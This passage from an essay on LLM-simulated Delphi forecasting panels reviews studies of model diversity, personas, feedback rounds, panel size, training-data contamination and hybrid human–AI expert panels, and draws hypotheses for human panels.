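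Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested feedback among simulated panelists on 202 yes-or-no questions with known answers. The questions came from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. One was whether new claims for US unemployment benefits would exceed 220,000 in a particular week. Three simulated panelists forecast each question independently, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median.

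Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others used three copies of one model. The panelists received either the same three pieces of background information or one piece each. The table shows the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.69.

| Group | Information | Before feedback | After feedback | p-value |
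|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Separate | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Same model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Same model | Separate | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Only the groups of different models with shared information improved by a statistically significant amount, about 4%. If feedback had no effect, at least one of four independent comparisons would still produce a p-value this low about 7% of the time, so the result needs repeating. But the same-model groups also had a chance to reconsider and did not improve, so reconsidering alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

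The study could not show whether panelists benefit from pooling separate facts, because the facts were little help. Before the exchange, panelists with all the background information were not significantly more accurate than those with none.

The models may also have learned some of the answers in training. Schneider and Schramm state that all three models' training data ended before the questions appeared, but Anthropic has said that Sonnet 4.5's training data run to July 2025, after the tournament quarter had ended. If Sonnet had learned some answers, the other models could have improved by copying its forecasts, while three copies of Sonnet could not have improved this way.

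Sonnet's same-model groups had the lowest log loss before feedback, at about 0.44, versus 0.48 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for Gemini. But each model answered a different third of the questions, and Sonnet may simply be a better forecaster. In either case, the mixed groups could improve because one member had something the others lacked.

Personas affect the estimates much less than the choice of model does. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model gave first-round estimates 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same persona on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. Feedback reduced the gap between personas to 0.5 points but left the gap between models at 4.4. On the malware questions, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the panels' estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

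In *AI-Delphi*, Nóbrega, Martinez and colleagues (2025) argue that a single model can supply diverse and independent participants if the personas have different backgrounds. They had ChatGPT answer as public figures such as the economist Thomas Piketty, and one of the real people agreed with 85% of the answers given in his name. His agreement suggests that a model can imitate a well-known person's published views, but it doesn't show whether several personas make independent errors.

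Telling a model to act as a compliance officer may prompt it to use knowledge it would otherwise have ignored, but cannot add knowledge missing from its training data, such as attacks that a human officer may know of but that never became public. Suppose that all copies of a model share an error of typically 5 percentage points, and that each copy also has its own error of typically 2 points. The correlation between their errors is then 0.86, which gives five copies an effective panel size of 1.12 independent panelists, and fifty copies 1.16.

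### Rounds and panel size

Simulated panels are well suited to testing how many rounds or panelists to use, but researchers have hardly begun to do this. None of these studies compares accuracy after two, three and four rounds.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which predates the ransomware study, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ran a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini with 40 expert roles. The panel answered 100 Metaculus questions, stopping when the standard deviation of its probabilities fell below 10 percentage points or after five rounds. The questions appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, so its training data is unlikely to have included the answers.

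Barrett and colleagues report that the panel was better calibrated on these questions than Metaculus's human forecasters. But they do not compare the panel's final forecasts with the first-round aggregate, so the result cannot show whether feedback helped. A panel can also be well calibrated without knowing much. If 40% of the questions resolve as "yes", a panel that answers 40% to every question is perfectly calibrated.

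The panel tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, although the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Barrett and colleagues then had the panel judge possible flaws in an argument that an AI system is safe. They treated standard deviations of 4 to 7 points as a sign of consistency, but copies of one model could agree this closely and all be wrong.

Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, varied the panel size across 12 five-round studies on the future of generative AI, half with 5 copies of GPT-4o-mini and half with 15. Out of 14 themes, such as geopolitical tension and regulation, the smaller panels raised an average of 7.5 and the larger ones 7.7, so tripling the panel added almost no variety. The panels did not produce dates or probabilities that could be scored for accuracy.

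Lorenz and Fritz similarly found that the medians and ranges hardly changed when they increased the GPT-5.1 panel for the sea-level questions from 5 to 14 panelists. This may mean that the larger panel was unnecessary, but it could also mean that all 14 panelists shared the same errors.

No published study appears to have used a simulated panel to forecast dates for AI capabilities and then scored the forecasts. The closest is the benchmark test in *Scalable Delphi*, but its simulated panels estimated the scores of AI systems that already existed.

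### AI alongside human experts

Other projects keep the human panel and use AI to support it. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the same questions as panels of six experts. In a study of chronic insomnia, its answers matched the direction of the panel majority's on 19 of 20 items. The exception was a newer class of sleeping drug, which Gemini endorsed based on short-term results, while the doctors were more cautious because long-term data were limited.

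Speed and Metwally measured agreement rather than accuracy. They also report that Gemini reproduced 38 of 40 conclusions from six earlier expert sources, although elsewhere in the paper they give the result as 84% of 32. They instructed the model to use only evidence that predated each source. But the sources were published between 2012 and 2024, so Gemini's training data may have included their conclusions, and an instruction cannot remove what a model has already learned. Both researchers did this work at Google Research, part of the company that makes Gemini.

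They also concluded that six senior experts were enough because the sixth added no new kinds of reasoning, but one facilitator classified all the reasons. In two further studies, on endurance and strength training, less experienced practitioners answered the same questions as the senior experts, but no second senior panel did. Such a panel could still reach a different conclusion, even if the first six experts had covered every type of argument.

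Mueller, Thoring and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* that AI can bring new perspectives to a panel but can't replace individual experts. In *AI-assisted Real-Time Spatial Delphi*, Calleo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) used AI to turn a panel's judgements about three Irish cities into policy proposals and pictures of possible futures. These may help panelists discuss a scenario, but they can't be measured for accuracy.

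### Hypotheses for human panels

The most useful hypothesis from these studies is that feedback helps when simulated panelists have different knowledge, not just different job titles. The same may be true of people, since panelists with identical information gained nothing from Delphi in Sniezek's 1990 experiment. Organisers could test this by comparing panels of researchers from one laboratory with panels drawn from several, using questions that resolve within months.

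Lorenz and Fritz also conclude that the first-round spread is a better guide to uncertainty than the final spread, as Dalkey found with students. They add that disagreement between models is another useful signal. For human panels, the equivalent might be disagreement between groups that rely on different evidence.

Organisers can use simulated panels to test their questions without assuming the models' forecasts are accurate. If the simulated answers reflect different readings of a question, the organisers can fix the wording before the experts see it.

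The best number of rounds probably differs between simulated and human panels. On the ransomware questions, feedback reduced the spread of the human experts' estimates by about 25% and that of the Opus 4.1 panel by about 60%. The GPT-5.1 panel's spread fell by only 20%, but it had started at about a seventh of the human spread. The two models responded so differently that a stopping rule based on one might not suit the other.

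The results on panel size do not transfer to human panels either. Simulated panelists do not drop out, get tired of reading comments or worry about what an employer will think. A fifteenth AI researcher might also know of an unpublished experiment that changes everyone's forecast, but a fifteenth copy of a model could use that experiment only if the organisers put it in the briefing.
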